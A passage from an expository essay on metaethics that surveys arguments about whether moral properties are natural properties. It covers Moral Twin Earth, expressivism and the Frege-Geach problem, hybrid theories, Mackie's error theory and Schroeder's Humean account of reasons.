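Therefore wrongness is *N*, and if each description on the list is natural, *N* presumably is too.

The usual objection is that having three sides (being trilateral) and having three angles (being triangular) seem to be different properties, even though every closed, straight-sided figure with one has the other. Elliott Sober, an American philosopher, supported this in 1982 by imagining a machine that examines straight-sided figures and responds to the number of angles. It seems to detect that a figure is triangular, not that it is trilateral. Jackson's defenders can reply that angles and sides are different parts of a figure,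 but that any figure with three of one has three of the other, so the two terms describe the same way for a figure to be. Metaphysicians still disagree about this, and the moral case is unlikely to settle it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions another objection, that a long list of alternatives may not amount to a property. The acts on Jackson's list might have nothing in common except that they are wrong. Jackson answers that they must share some natural pattern, because people learn the word "wrong" from a limited number of examples and then apply it to new cases. That seems plausible, but a non-naturalist can say that people learn to recognise wrongness itself.

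The argument depends mainly on the premise about properties. Moore could accept that goodness depends on a thing's natural features in every possible world and still insist that goodness is a further property. Jackson's premise rules this out. Even if the argument succeeds, it gives no more reason than supervenience alone to favour one reduction over another. It also does not help anyone measure wrongness, because one must already know which acts are wrong to write the list.

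### Moral Twin Earth

Moore complained that philosophers who define "good" differently can't contradict one another. In the early 1990s the American philosophers Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons developed a similar complaint against synthetic naturalism. In *Troubles for new wave moral semantics* (1992), they present it as a revival of the open question argument. McPherson counts the two arguments as the most influential semantic challenges to normative realism.

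Their model is Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment. Twin Earth is a planet just like ours, except that the liquid in its rivers is XYZ, a different compound that looks and tastes like H2O. The inhabitants call it "water". Visitors from Earth would at first suppose that the word means the same on both planets, but after analysing the liquid they would conclude that "water" on Twin Earth means XYZ. If a visitor said "Water is H2O" and a local said "Water is not H2O", both would be right, and they wouldn't be disagreeing.

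Horgan and Timmons then describe Moral Twin Earth, whose inhabitants use the words "good" and "right" to evaluate actions, people and institutions, much as we do. But suppose that a property described by some consequentialist theory regulates the use of "right" on Earth, while a property described by a theory of duties regulates it on Moral Twin Earth. The difference might arise because the inhabitants feel guilt more readily than we do and sympathy less readily. A visitor from Earth says the nurse's lie was right because it left people better off, and a local says it wasn't right because the nurse had a duty not to deceive.

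If "right" refers to whatever property regulates its use, the visitor and the local are talking about different things, and both may be speaking truly. But Horgan and Timmons think most people who hear the story will say that the two disagree about morality. The visitor's and the local's words seem to mean the same, which they wouldn't if they worked like "water". Horgan and Timmons conclude that a causal theory of reference is false for moral words. *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step* (Horgan and Timmons 1996) argues that naturalists who keep the theory end up as relativists, since each community's moral claims will be true of its own property.

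Horgan and Timmons's argument directly challenges an account of how moral words refer, and only indirectly the claim that goodness is a natural property. Still, they expect a similar story to work against any such account a naturalist proposes, as the blog post *moral twin earth* (2011) explains. They have since adapted the argument to Jackson's functionalism by imagining two planets whose mature folk moralities differ.

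### Replies to Moral Twin Earth

Väyrynen (2018), in *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, argues that Boyd's theory was never vulnerable to that thought experiment. Boyd requires that a property influence how people use a word, and that this influence improve their knowledge of the property. Horgan and Timmons's description of the two planets doesn't establish the second condition. They could presumably add that each community is learning more about its own property. But the more clearly we imagine that, the less obvious it is that both communities are investigating the same thing.

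Copp replied in 2000 that one word can be a good translation of another without referring to exactly the same thing. A phrase book can reasonably translate a foreign word as "bread" even if the word also covers some loaves that English speakers would call cake. The twins' "right" plays the same part in their lives as ours does in ours, so we should translate it as "right". This explains why the words seem equivalent, but it doesn't fully explain why the visitor and the local seem to contradict each other, since people who discover that they mean different things by a word normally stop arguing.

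David Plunkett and Tim Sundell gave a better explanation of that in 2013. They argued that people who mean different things by a word can still disagree, because they may be disagreeing about how to use it. Two sports fans who argue about whether a racehorse was a great athlete may know the same facts about the horse but disagree about what should count as an athlete. People care much more about what counts as right, because they use the word "right" to decide what to do.

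Dowell (2014), in *The Metaethical Insignificance of Moral Twin Earth*, accepts for the sake of argument that people react as Horgan and Timmons say, but denies that the reaction is evidence about meaning. In Putnam's story, people consider whether to apply their own word "water" to a new liquid, whereas in the moral story they judge whether their word means the same as a word in an imaginary language they don't speak. Dowell argues that competent speakers needn't be good at the second task. Children learn roughly ten words a day, many of them from a single encounter. A blind child who recognises water by taste and feel can use the word as successfully as a sighted child who lives by the sea, and neither has to know what would make a foreign word mean the same.

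Dowell prefers an account like the American philosopher Ruth Millikan's, on which a signal's meaning depends on what has made it worth using. For example, beavers slap the water with their tails when they sense danger, and other beavers take cover. Most slaps are false alarms, but a slap still means danger because taking cover is useful only when there is danger. If moral words work like this, their meaning depends on facts about their history that an ordinary speaker may not know.

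Dowell makes a good case that intuitions about imaginary languages are poor evidence for a theory of meaning. Giving them no weight seems too strong, since people who translate real languages also begin with similarities in use. She also has to accept that if the two words track different properties, the visitor and the local are not contradicting each other, however sure both are that they disagree.

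Other naturalists accept the intuition and change the theory of reference. Mark van Roojen, and later Billy Dunaway and Tristram McPherson, appeal to reference magnetism, Lewis's idea that what a word refers to depends partly on how people use it and partly on which properties mark real divisions in the world. If people in two villages talk about gold, and those in one regularly mistake pyrite for it, both groups still refer to gold, because gold is a genuine kind and "gold or local pyrite" is not. Similarly, if one moral property stands out in this way, "right" could refer to it on both planets, and people on at least one planet would often be wrong about what is right.

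This would allow the visitor and the local to disagree. But it requires one property to stand out, and by the standards of physics, neither maximising happiness nor fulfilling duties seems to. Van Roojen suggests that a property can stand out by the standards of a particular discipline, in this case ethics. In *Good on Twin Earth* (1997), Geoffrey Sayre-McCord calls the argument a serious challenge but mistaken, and makes the related suggestion that moral words pick out the kinds that the best moral theory recognises. Both proposals are sensible, but they mean that we have to do some ethics before we can say what "right" refers to.

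### What people say about such cases

Horgan and Timmons rely on what people would naturally say, which psychologists can test. Several experiments come close to the Moral Twin Earth case, though they weren't designed around Boyd's theory. In 2011 Hagop Sarkissian and colleagues asked people about two individuals who made opposite judgements about the same act. When both came from the participants' own culture, most thought at least one had to be mistaken. They were less inclined to think so when one came from an isolated warrior society, and less still when one was an extraterrestrial with very different values.

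Justin Khoo and Joshua Knobe reported in 2018 that, in some such conflicts, people say both that the speakers disagree and that neither need be wrong. If people can see a disagreement without thinking that one side must be wrong, Horgan and Timmons cannot safely infer from the apparent disagreement that the two words share a meaning.

Pölzler and Wright (2019), in *Anti-Realist Pluralism*, found that most participants denied that there are objective truths about most or all moral issues. The study concerned morality in general, not imaginary planets, but it casts doubt on how many people share the intuition that one of the twins must be wrong. It doesn't help moral realists much, because they believe in the kind of objective moral truths that most participants denied.

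Intuitions about water are less uniform than the comparison assumes. Kevin Tobia, George Newman and Knobe found in 2020 that people think the liquid on Twin Earth is water in one sense but not in another. If ordinary speakers don't treat "water" as Putnam supposed, it is harder to show that "right" works differently. Horgan and Timmons have defended the intuitions about "right" in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*, a reply to Jorn Sonderholm's attempt to debunk them.

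Even a complete theory of what the words mean might not tell the visitor what to do. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) imagines someone who knows all the facts about what is right, and about what is right in the twins' sense, but can still ask which set of facts to consult in deciding what to do. No discovery about the reference of "right" seems to answer this question. A naturalist could say that the visitor ought to do what is right, but the local could use the same words in the twins' language to recommend the opposite.

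### Whether an identity could be informative

In *On What Matters* (2011), the British philosopher Derek Parfit argued against synthetic identities. Suppose, as a naturalist might say, that being right is the same property as maximising happiness. Then "acts that maximise happiness are right" attributes only one property to those acts, so it gives the same information as the trivial claim "acts that maximise happiness maximise happiness". But the first claim is plainly substantial, since Kant would have rejected it and someone who came to believe it might live differently. Parfit concludes that rightness must be a different property from maximising happiness.

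The obvious reply is that "water is H2O" is also an identity, yet it was informative to the chemists who discovered it. Copp and other naturalists argue that moral identities can be informative in the same way, because we think of one property under two different concepts. Someone who learns that the morning star is the evening star learns something, although both are Venus.

Parfit anticipated this. He thought that scientific identities are informative because they relate one property to others. The old concept of heat was roughly that of whatever property makes things melt, expand and feel hot. This left a gap, which physicists filled by discovering that the property is molecular energy. Parfit denied that the concept of rightness has such a gap.

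Jackson's functionalism explains how identifying rightness with a natural property could be informative. If "right" means "having the property that plays a certain role in mature folk morality", then learning that maximising happiness plays that role is like learning that molecular energy makes things melt. Boyd can say something similar about the property that regulates our use of "right". The informative facts would then be natural facts about roles and causes. Parfit would object that these facts leave out what is normative about rightness, but that is a further objection, which triviality alone doesn't establish.

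His argument is therefore strongest against someone who identifies rightness with maximising happiness and says nothing about how we otherwise think of rightness. It does not apply to Sturgeon, who proposes no such identity.

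## The expressivist objection

Suppose someone knows everything about the nurse's lie that Bentham, Lewis or Railton would consider relevant, including how well the patient slept, what the family never got to say, and how fully informed people would react. Moore thought one could still ask whether the lie was good, because goodness is a further property. Expressivists agree that the question stays open, but they deny that there is a further property to discover. They think that to judge the lie wrong is to take a stand against it, perhaps by disapproving of it or planning not to tell such lies. On their view, the question stays open because a person could know all the facts without having taken a stand.

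### From exclamations to plans

The British philosopher A. J. Ayer, in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), would have welcomed a successful reduction because it would have made ethics a branch of psychology or sociology. But he thought no reduction captured what people mean. A person can say without self-contradiction that it is sometimes wrong to cause the greatest happiness, or that some things most people approve of are not good. Ayer concluded that "You acted wrongly in stealing that money" states no more than "You stole that money". The word "wrongly" works like a tone of horror or extra exclamation marks. Philosophers call this view emotivism.

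According to emotivism, moral judgements express feelings rather than report them. Someone can report boredom by saying "I am bored" or express it by yawning, and a yawn is neither true nor false. Ayer thought moral judgements are neither true nor false either, so he had to deny that people can contradict each other about values. He claimed that they are really arguing about facts, such as motives and effects, and that once they agree about those there is nothing left to argue about. This is hard to believe of two colleagues who know exactly what the nurse did and what came of it, but want the hospital to adopt opposite rules.

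The American philosopher Charles Stevenson gave a better account of such cases in *The Emotive Meaning of Ethical Terms* (1937). If one friend wants to go to the cinema and another to the symphony, they disagree even if neither believes anything false. Stevenson called this "disagreement in interest", as opposed to "disagreement in belief". Facts, such as who is conducting, often help to resolve it. But a sympathetic person and a cold one might know all the consequences of a public dole and still disagree about whether it would be good.

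Stevenson also thought that goodness must be "magnetic", meaning that anyone who recognises a thing as good becomes more inclined to favour it. He used this to reject definitions based on other people's approval, since someone can know that the majority approves of a thing without becoming more inclined to favour it. He also considered defining "good" as "what most people would approve of if they knew its nature and consequences", which resembles later dispositional theories. He objected that this makes the number of people who would approve the final proof of goodness, and that people with aristocratic views would call that number irrelevant. Railton's decision to give everyone's interests equal weight invites a similar complaint, although he doesn't count votes.

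Stevenson said that the difference between older theories and his own was like the difference between describing a desert and irrigating it. The comparison exaggerates how far moral judgement is about influencing other people, because a nurse who privately decides that a lie was wrong needn't be trying to influence anybody. The British philosopher R. M. Hare objected that telling people to do something is different from getting them to do it. According to his own theory, prescriptivism, to call an act wrong is to prescribe that nobody, oneself included, do it in relevantly similar circumstances.

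Hare imagined a missionary who lands on an island of cannibals with a grammar book that translates one of their words as "good". The islanders apply the word to people who are bold and collect many scalps, whereas the missionary applies "good" to people who are meek and collect none. If each word merely described people, the missionary and the islanders would be talking about different qualities and would have nothing to disagree about. But they obviously disagree about what sort of person to admire. *Return to Moral Twin Earth* (Merli 2020) explains that Hare therefore took the evaluative meaning of "good" to be primary and any description it carries to be secondary. Horgan and Timmons later used the same idea against theories like Boyd's, and naturalists can answer Hare in the same ways that they answer Horgan and Timmons.

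Hare's *The Language of Morals* (1952) also advises putting the value words of a moral argument in the general premise and stating the facts of the case in words that have definite tests. On his view, someone who accepts a general premise such as "whatever calms a patient is right" is accepting a policy.

The two leading recent expressivists are Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard. Blackburn's programme is quasi-realism, which the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2012) describes as the attempt to explain all the seemingly factual features of moral practice without supposing that moral judgements describe facts. If quasi-realism succeeds, an expressivist can say that it is true that cruelty is wrong, and even that some people don't know this. For Gibbard, to judge that something is the thing to do is to plan to do it. People can plan for situations they will never be in, such as being Caesar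 at the Rubicon. So to judge that the nurse shouldn't have lied is roughly to plan not to lie if one is ever in exactly the nurse's position.

### The argument from motivation

Stevenson's remark about magnetism contains the beginnings of an argument that goes back to Hume:

1. Anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong is moved, at least slightly, not to do it.
2. A belief about a natural fact doesn't move anyone unless they also have a suitable desire.
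3. So judging an act to be wrong is not just believing a natural fact.

Lonnie illustrates the second premise. Learning that milk will make him worse would turn him against it only if he wanted to get better. Some philosophers think moral beliefs are an exception and can move people on their own. Naturalists seldom argue this, because a belief about pleasure or social cooperation doesn't seem special enough to be an exception.

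The first premise has to describe a necessary connection. Nearly everyone who believes that a stove is hot avoids touching it, but nobody concludes that "hot" expresses an attitude, because people's dislike of burns explains the connection. A naturalist can similarly explain the moral case by saying that most people want to avoid doing wrong. The moral realist David Brink defended this sort of reply in the 1980s by appealing to the amoralist, a person who sincerely judges that an act is wrong but does not care. If such a person is possible, the first premise is false.

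Hare's reply is that an amoralist who says lying is wrong uses the word as if in inverted commas, to mean "what other people call wrong". This is surely true of some people. But a nurse might conclude, against the opinion of everyone else on the ward, that comforting lies are wrong, and go on telling them without a qualm. This nurse isn't reporting anyone else's opinion. An expressivist has to say that the nurse hasn't really judged the lies to be wrong, and it is hard to see any reason to say so except that the theory requires it.

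Other expressivists weaken the premise. A severely depressed person may think they ought to visit a friend but feel no inclination to go, so perhaps such judgements move people only when they are in a normal state of mind. Gibbard can say that people make plans and then fail to act on them. These replies deal with depression and weakness of will, but Brink's amoralist has neither.

In a survey the philosopher Shaun Nichols published in 2002, most respondents said that a psychopath who didn't care about hurting others could still really understand that it was wrong. This gives Brink some support, but respondents may have meant only that the psychopath knows what society forbids, which Hare would allow.

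Michael Smith argued that Brink's side has trouble explaining how good people are motivated. Suppose an honest colleague persuades the nurse that comforting lies are wrong, and the nurse at once becomes reluctant to tell them. If a desire separate from the moral judgment explains the change, it is presumably a desire to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be. Smith thinks this misdescribes good people, who care directly about their patients and about honesty. He calls it a fetish to care about rightness as such. That seems too harsh. A nurse who has stopped caring about a difficult patient, but looks after him properly because it is right, is not obviously a worse person for having that motive.

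The amoralist therefore makes it doubtful that every moral judgement motivates the person who makes it. This doesn't show that the connection between moral judgement and motivation is accidental, since a whole population of amoralists is harder to imagine than one. If the islanders had a word for acts that reduce happiness, but none of them was ever inclined to avoid such acts or to blame anyone for them, the missionary would have no good reason to translate the word as "wrong". Naturalists can accept this, provided they agree that a word counts as a moral word partly because of what people do with it.

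### Lying and little brothers

Ayer and Hare explain what people are doing when they call something wrong. But people also use the word when they aren't condemning anything, as in the second line of this argument, which Blackburn made famous:

1. Lying is wrong.
2. If lying is wrong, getting your little brother to lie is wrong.
3. So getting your little brother to lie is wrong.

Someone who sees nothing wrong with lying can accept the second line, so "lying is wrong" doesn't express disapproval there. But if the phrase means one thing in the first line and another in the second, the argument fails in the same way as "This river has a bank, and anything with a bank can lend money, so this river can lend money". Peter Geach and John Searle independently made this objection in the 1960s. Geach credited the idea behind it to the German logician Gottlob Frege, so philosophers call it the Frege-Geach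 problem.

The Frege-Geach problem extends beyond arguments. Schroeder (2008), in *What is the Frege-Geach Problem?*, points out that "wrong" fits into every construction that "green" fits into, with the same results. People can wonder whether lying is wrong, hope that it isn't, or say that it used to be. If moral words have a different kind of meaning from descriptive ones, it is surprising that the difference never appears in grammar.

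Hare replied in 1970 that everyone has to explain how the meanings of complex sentences depend on their parts. "This is not green" is true in different circumstances from "This is green", but "green" means the same in both, because "not" changes the conditions for truth in a regular way. Similarly, "not" and "if" could convert the attitude that suits a simple moral sentence into the one that suits a complex sentence. This answers the charge of ambiguity, but it is incomplete until someone specifies the conversions. Regularity alone is not enough, since, as Schroeder observes, a rule that turned every negated sentence into a promise to get married before July would also be regular.

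A quicker solution assumes that "It is true that lying is wrong" means no more than "Lying is wrong". If moral sentences can be true in this undemanding sense, perhaps ordinary logic applies to them without further explanation. The philosopher James Dreier invented a word to show why more explanation is needed. Suppose that people greet Bob with "Hiyo, Bob!" and later start saying "Bob is hiyo" to greet him. The new sentence is grammatical, and people could stipulate that the usual rules of inference apply to it. But they still wouldn't know what "If Bob is hiyo, then there is a dingo about" means.

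### Blackburn's and Gibbard's solutions

In 1984 Blackburn proposed that a conditional expresses an attitude towards other attitudes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embedding Problem Response Strategies*, the second line of his argument expresses approval of following disapproval of lying with disapproval of getting your brother to lie. Someone who accepts both premises but doesn't disapprove of getting a little brother to lie has what Blackburn calls "a fractured sensibility", meaning that their attitudes don't fit together in the way they approve of.

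Mark van Roojen showed in 1996 that this explanation counts some invalid arguments as valid. On Blackburn's theory, the sentence "It is wrong to disapprove of lying without also disapproving of getting your little brother to lie" expresses much the same attitude as the conditional, so replacing the conditional with it should leave the argument valid. But the premises that lying is wrong and that a certain combination of attitudes is wrong don't entail that getting your little brother to lie is wrong. A person who accepts those premises and rejects the conclusion has attitudes they disapprove of, which is a failing, like thinking that lying is wrong and lying anyway, but not a contradiction.

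Gibbard's solution is more systematic. He pairs every complete way the world could be with every complete and consistent set of norms or, in his later work, with every complete plan. A factual belief rules out pairs because of their worlds, and a moral judgement rules out pairs because of their plans. Let *L* be the set of pairs in which the plan forbids lying, and *B* the set in which it forbids getting your little brother to lie. The conditional leaves every pair that is either outside *L* or inside *B*. Accepting both premises therefore leaves

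$$L\cap(\overline{L}\cup B)=L\cap B\subseteq B$$

Every remaining pair is in *B*, so a person who accepts the premises has already ruled out any plan that permits getting the brother to lie. The method also handles mixed sentences such as "Either the patient knew the risk or the nurse acted wrongly", because each pair contains facts and a plan.

The logic works, but a moral realist could use the same sets to represent beliefs about moral facts. Gibbard's theory is expressivist because he holds that ruling out a plan is a state of planning and not a belief. He therefore has to say what that state is, which is harder than it looks for judgements that something is *not* wrong.

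### One attitude or thousands

The difficulty comes from the small word "not", as Nicholas Unwin pointed out around 2000. There are three places to put it in a report of what the nurse thinks, but only two in a report of what the nurse disapproves of:

| What the nurse thinks | The matching attitude |
|---|---|
| The nurse thinks that lying is wrong | The nurse disapproves of lying |
| The nurse doesn't think that lying is wrong | The nurse doesn't disapprove of lying |
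| The nurse thinks that not lying is wrong | The nurse disapproves of not lying |
| The nurse thinks that lying is not wrong | ? |

The missing attitude can't be a lack of disapproval, because a nurse who has never considered the matter also lacks disapproval. It can't be disapproval of something else either. Suppose that "Wearing a hat is not wrong" expresses disapproval of some conduct *x*, and "Going bareheaded is not wrong" expresses disapproval of some conduct *y*. To explain why each sentence contradicts the claim that the act is wrong, *x* must be incompatible with wearing a hat, and *y* with going bareheaded. But then *x* and *y* are incompatible with each other, so the two sentences should also contradict each other, yet most people consistently believe both.

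The expressivists Blackburn, Gibbard, and Horgan and Timmons all introduce a further attitude, something like tolerance, that disagrees with disapproval. There are similar gaps for "and", "everything" and the past tense, and for combinations of these, so the attitudes multiply. Schroeder says that Horgan and Timmons are soon committed to thousands of them. He objects that this amounts to saying that a complex sentence expresses whatever state of mind would give it the right logical properties, without saying what that state is. Gibbard replies that everybody has to assume at some point that some states of mind conflict. This is a fair point, but someone who explains ordinary beliefs needs to assume only that it is incoherent to believe inconsistent things, while the expressivist needs a new assumption for each new attitude.

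In his book *Being For*, also from 2008, Schroeder worked out what he considered the most promising alternative. On this view, "lying is wrong" expresses being *for* blaming people for lying. The extra verb gives "not" one more place to go. A nurse who thinks lying isn't wrong is for *not* blaming people for it, while an undecided nurse isn't for either. The account therefore needs only one attitude, and judgements conflict because their objects do, as with beliefs.

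The theory has trouble with sentences that combine moral and factual claims. If "or" means the same in "Lying is wrong or the patient slept" as it does elsewhere, both halves must express the same type of attitude. Believing that the patient slept must then also consist in being for something, which Schroeder takes to be proceeding as if the patient slept. After further changes to the theory, even a simple belief involves two such attitudes. Expressivists wanted to separate moral judgement from factual belief, but this theory explains both in terms of the same attitude. Schroeder also expected trouble with tense and with words such as "most" and "might", and he took all these problems as evidence against expressivism. Horgan and Timmons take them as a reason to keep the many attitudes in their own theory.

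The naturalist has no comparable problem. If "wrong" refers to a property, "if lying is wrong" is no harder to explain than "if grass is green". This is a considerable advantage, but Moore and everyone else who thinks moral words refer to properties share it.

### Measuring valuing without measuring value

An expressivist can be a thorough naturalist about valuing. Attitudes and plans are psychological states, and psychologists can study them as they study fear. An expressivist could accept Schwitzgebel's account of valuing and use it to find out how much the nurse values honesty. Ayer even allowed a descriptive use of "wrong", in which calling conduct wrong means that it offends the moral sense of a particular society, and a sociologist can check whether it does.

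But measuring how much people value something does not measure its value. Suppose a hospital surveys its patients and finds that nine in ten disapprove of comforting lies. A manager who reads the survey learns what the patients think. To conclude that the lies are wrong, the manager would have to disapprove of them too, and might instead decide that the patients are too strict. Even if a perfect brain scan showed that the manager disapproved of comforting lies, the manager could believe the result and hope to get over the attitude. Stevenson makes the general point that psychologists discover how people's interests are or can be directed, whereas someone who makes an ethical judgement is directing them.

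Expressivists also avoid the conclusion that made Lewis uncomfortable, that cruelty to the sick would come close to being good if people were disposed to value it. Blackburn treats "If we approved of cruelty, cruelty would be good" as a moral claim expressing a willingness to let approval decide how to treat people. He rejects it because he disapproves of cruelty whatever anyone feels about it. A critic may suspect that he is only expressing his own attitude, but on his theory any answer to a moral question involves doing so.

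Gibbard partly agrees with the reductionists. He argues that anyone who plans for every possible situation has to choose acts by their natural features, since there is nothing else to go by. A complete plan thus picks out some natural property, perhaps a very complicated one, that makes an act the thing to do. Gibbard concludes that there is such a property and that only the concept of being the thing to do is non-natural. He also uses this to explain supervenience. But to say which property it is, one has to adopt a plan, so a scientist who measured pleasure to find out what to do would already have planned to pursue pleasure.

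### Judgements that both describe and express

A naturalist can try to accommodate the expressivists with a hybrid theory, according to which moral judgements both express attitudes and describe things. Eggers, in *Nothing new in Ecumenia*, notes that Stevenson and Hare had already given moral words both kinds of meaning. In Stevenson's example, calling Miss Jones an "old maid" attributes the same age and marital status to her as calling her an "elderly spinster", but it will offend her much more.

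Frege's example of "cur" shows how this could solve the Frege-Geach problem. The word describes an animal as a dog and conveys contempt for it, yet it works normally in logical arguments. "If that cur is asleep, the postman is safe" makes sense and conveys the contempt, even though the speaker hasn't said that the dog is asleep. David Copp and Daniel Boisvert propose that moral words work similarly. If "wrong" describes an act as harmful to social cooperation and also expresses disapproval of all such acts, the argument about the little brother is valid because of what it describes. Its premises already express the same general disapproval as its conclusion, so the conclusion introduces no new attitude.

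Michael Ridge and Stephen Barker prefer versions in which the description depends on what the speaker approves of. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who disapproves of all and only sour things describes a thing as sour by calling it "wrong". This keeps the description closely tied to the attitude. But a speaker whose attitudes changed halfway through an argument would be using "wrong" in two senses, which was Geach's original complaint. Listeners who didn't know the speaker's attitudes also wouldn't know what the speaker had said.

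The version with a fixed description avoids both problems, but the comparison with "cur" fails in reports of belief. "Sarah thinks that cur is asleep" conveys the speaker's contempt for the dog, whereas "Sarah thinks that cursing is wrong" attributes disapproval to Sarah and none to the speaker. The hybrid theorist needs the disapproval to be Sarah's to explain why she doesn't curse.

If these theories treat the attitude as only something the word conventionally conveys, an amoralist who says "lying is wrong" may be saying something true in a misleading way, like a person who calls a much-loved dog a cur. This is a plausible description of the amoralist, but it makes the amoralist's *belief* complete without the attitude, so the theory no longer explains why moral beliefs, as distinct from moral remarks, tend to move people. If the attitude is part of the judgement, the theory explains this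 but implies that the amoralist doesn't really make the judgement.

A naturalist who adopts a hybrid theory still has to say which property "wrong" describes, and defend the answer against Moore's objection and the missionary example. If the islanders' word describes a different property from ours, then on this theory we disagree with them only in attitude, as Stevenson said. And even if "wrong" describes harm to cooperation, so that someone could measure wrongness, the measurement wouldn't give anyone a reason to share the attitude the word expresses. A person who didn't share it could stop using the word, as many people have stopped saying "old maid".

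Merli suggests a different compromise, combining naturalism about morality with expressivism about the final decision what to do. He points out that people can say "It would be financially crazy to take this trip!" either to urge someone to stay at home or to encourage them to go anyway. The financial facts are the same in both cases. If moral rightness is a natural property, investigation might similarly show that the nurse's lie was wrong, but the nurse would still have to decide whether to tell it to the next frightened patient.

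## The error-theoretic objection

Error theorists think Merli's compromise leaves out much of what people mean by "wrong". If the lie was wrong, then the nurse has a reason not to repeat it, and would still have that reason after losing all interest in honesty. This idea leads to an argument against reduction with two steps:

1. Anyone who judges an act wrong takes its wrongness to have authority over people, whatever those people want.
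2. No natural fact has that kind of authority.

Error theorists agree with Moore that moral judgements are beliefs about non-natural properties, but they think nothing has such properties. So on their view, if only natural facts exist, nothing is wrong, and every judgement that something is wrong is false. The same goes for judgements that something is right, good or ought to be done.

According to the error theory, the nurse's lie wasn't wrong, but it wasn't permissible either, because "permissible" is also a moral word. The philosopher Bart Streumer makes this point in *Are there true philosophical theories that we cannot believe?*, a blog post for Oxford University Press. Similarly, someone who slides a salt cellar across a table has made neither a legal nor an illegal move in chess.

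### What Mackie found strange

Some requirements, which Kant called hypothetical imperatives, depend on what a person wants. In an example of Philippa Foot's, which Smith retells in the 1989 symposium with Lewis, a man who wants to go home should catch the noon train. If he stops wanting to go home, it is no longer true that he should catch it. Moral requirements seem to be categorical, meaning that they apply whatever a person wants. A cruel man has acted wrongly even if kindness would have got him nothing he wanted.

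Foot pointed out that rules of etiquette are categorical in the same sense. Etiquette requires a third-person reply to a letter written in the third person, and someone who replies in the first person has broken this rule whether or not he cares about it. But nobody thinks this makes him irrational. So a rule can apply to people who don't care about it without having real authority over them.

J. L. Mackie, the Australian philosopher who gave the best-known argument for the error theory in 1977, did not object to rules of this kind. He thought that chess and promising are institutions with their own requirements, and that participants can properly speak of reasons to comply. He could therefore agree with Searle that the rules of promising oblige Jones to pay the five dollars, while denying that logic forces anyone to accept those rules. He even thought it natural to say that a stranger's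 suffering gives a passer-by a reason to help, whatever the passer-by wants. But he thought such talk was legitimate only within an institution, and he rejected requirements that "simply are there, in the nature of things".

Mackie's argument from queerness is that values with that kind of authority would be "utterly different from anything else in the universe", and that people would need a special faculty to detect them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mackie's Arguments for the Moral Error Theory* points out that the claim about detection adds little, since people would need a strange faculty only if the values were already strange.

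Mackie gives two illustrations of such values. The first is Plato's Form of the Good, where anyone who understands that a thing is good is moved to pursue it. A believer in objective values can do without this feature. *The Argument from Queerness* describes one such reply, that value judgements reliably move people only when they are rational. The second illustration comes from the eighteenth-century English philosopher Samuel Clarke, who thought that some acts are fitting in some situations. On his view, the patient's question would have a demand for a certain sort of answer built into it. This built-in demand is harder to give up, because a moral requirement that gave nobody a reason to do anything would hardly be a requirement.

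The philosopher Jonas Olson relies only on an argument of the second kind. In *Moral Error Theory* (2014), he finds irreducibly normative reasons too strange to accept. Such a reason would be a fact that counts in favour of an act, and not because of what anybody wants or the rules of some practice. He also considers whether it is strange that moral facts should supervene on natural ones, that people should know about them, or that knowing about them should move people, but he thinks a moral realist can answer all three worries.

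Olson's version is better because the amoralist doesn't refute it, but it won't persuade someone who doesn't find such reasons strange. Physicists believe in many strange things, though usually because those things explain what they observe. Mackie further argued that values don't explain what we observe. Some cultures approve of monogamy and others don't, and he thought it much more likely that people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously than that one culture has better access to the moral facts about marriage. This is convincing about monogamy but less so about cruelty, which people condemn in societies that otherwise live very differently. The cultures that disagree about monogamy might also share a deeper principle, such as that marriage should suit the people in it.

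### Non-naturalists and the same two steps

Parfit, Enoch and the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon agree with Mackie that any moral fact would have authority over people regardless of what they want, and that no natural fact has such authority. But they think that some moral judgements are true, so they conclude that some facts aren't natural. Philosophers call their case against naturalism the normativity objection.

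Scientists study what the universe contains and the causal laws that govern it, whereas moral facts concern what matters and what people have reason to do. A reductionist can describe how well the patient slept and what informed people would have wanted, but, on this objection, such facts are the wrong kind to be the fact that the nurse shouldn't have lied. Enoch says natural and normative properties are "just too different". Ludwig Wittgenstein said he could see "in a flash of light" that no description would capture what he meant by absolute value, and that he would reject any description from the outset.

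Wittgenstein's remark illustrates the trouble with this objection. If someone would reject every reduction before hearing it, their rejection of a particular one is not much evidence against it. Schroeder therefore asks non-naturalists to name some truth about the normative that every reduction would get wrong. He also offers an explanation for why normative and natural properties seem so different. Normative concepts such as "wrong" and "ought" are connected to one another by definition, but none of them is connected by definition to a natural concept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Enoch's view that this lack of connection may be better explained by there being two kinds of property. But we would expect the same lack of connection if the identity were synthetic, so it is not much evidence for either view.

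Error theorists and non-naturalists still have to settle whether all facts are natural. A non-naturalist can say that the wrongness of torturing people for fun is more certain than any general theory of what exists. Richard Joyce, probably the most prominent error theorist since Mackie, now tries not to depend on a single argument and, according to *How to Argue for the Error Theory*, criticises both Mackie and his own earlier work for relying too heavily on one or two. In his recent book, *Morality: From Error to Fiction*, he argues from naturalism, from the unreliability of moral intuitions, and from the claim that moral facts would require a kind of responsibility nobody has. Jaquet (2025), in *Some Concerns about Richard Joyce's Morality*, objects that the argument from naturalism presupposes that there are only physical facts, which is most of what non-naturalists deny.

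A reductionist can't take either side, since both think natural facts lack the authority that morality needs. One response is to show that some natural facts do have this authority.

### Reasons as what promotes desires

Schroeder attempts this in *Slaves of the Passions* (2007). He starts from the view, which Scanlon helped popularise, that all other normative concepts can be analysed in terms of reasons. For something to be good, for instance, might be for there to be reasons to favour it. If reasons are natural, then so is everything built out of them.

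In Schroeder's example, there will be dancing at a party. Ronnie loves dancing and Bradley hates it, so the fact that there will be dancing is a reason for Ronnie to go but not for Bradley. Schroeder generalises that a fact is a reason for someone to do something if it helps to explain why doing it would promote an object of one of that person's desires. He proposes this version of the Humean theory of reasons as a synthetic identity, so he isn't troubled if a competent speaker can doubt it.

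The theory seems to provide too few reasons. If the nurse doesn't care about honesty, or about anything that honesty would promote, the nurse apparently has no reason to be honest. But Schroeder argues that everyone has some of the same reasons, because certain things help with whatever a person wants. For example, everyone has a reason to have true beliefs, since it is hard to pursue any aim without them. He hopes that moral reasons have the same structure, so that they depend on people having desires but not on which desires they have.

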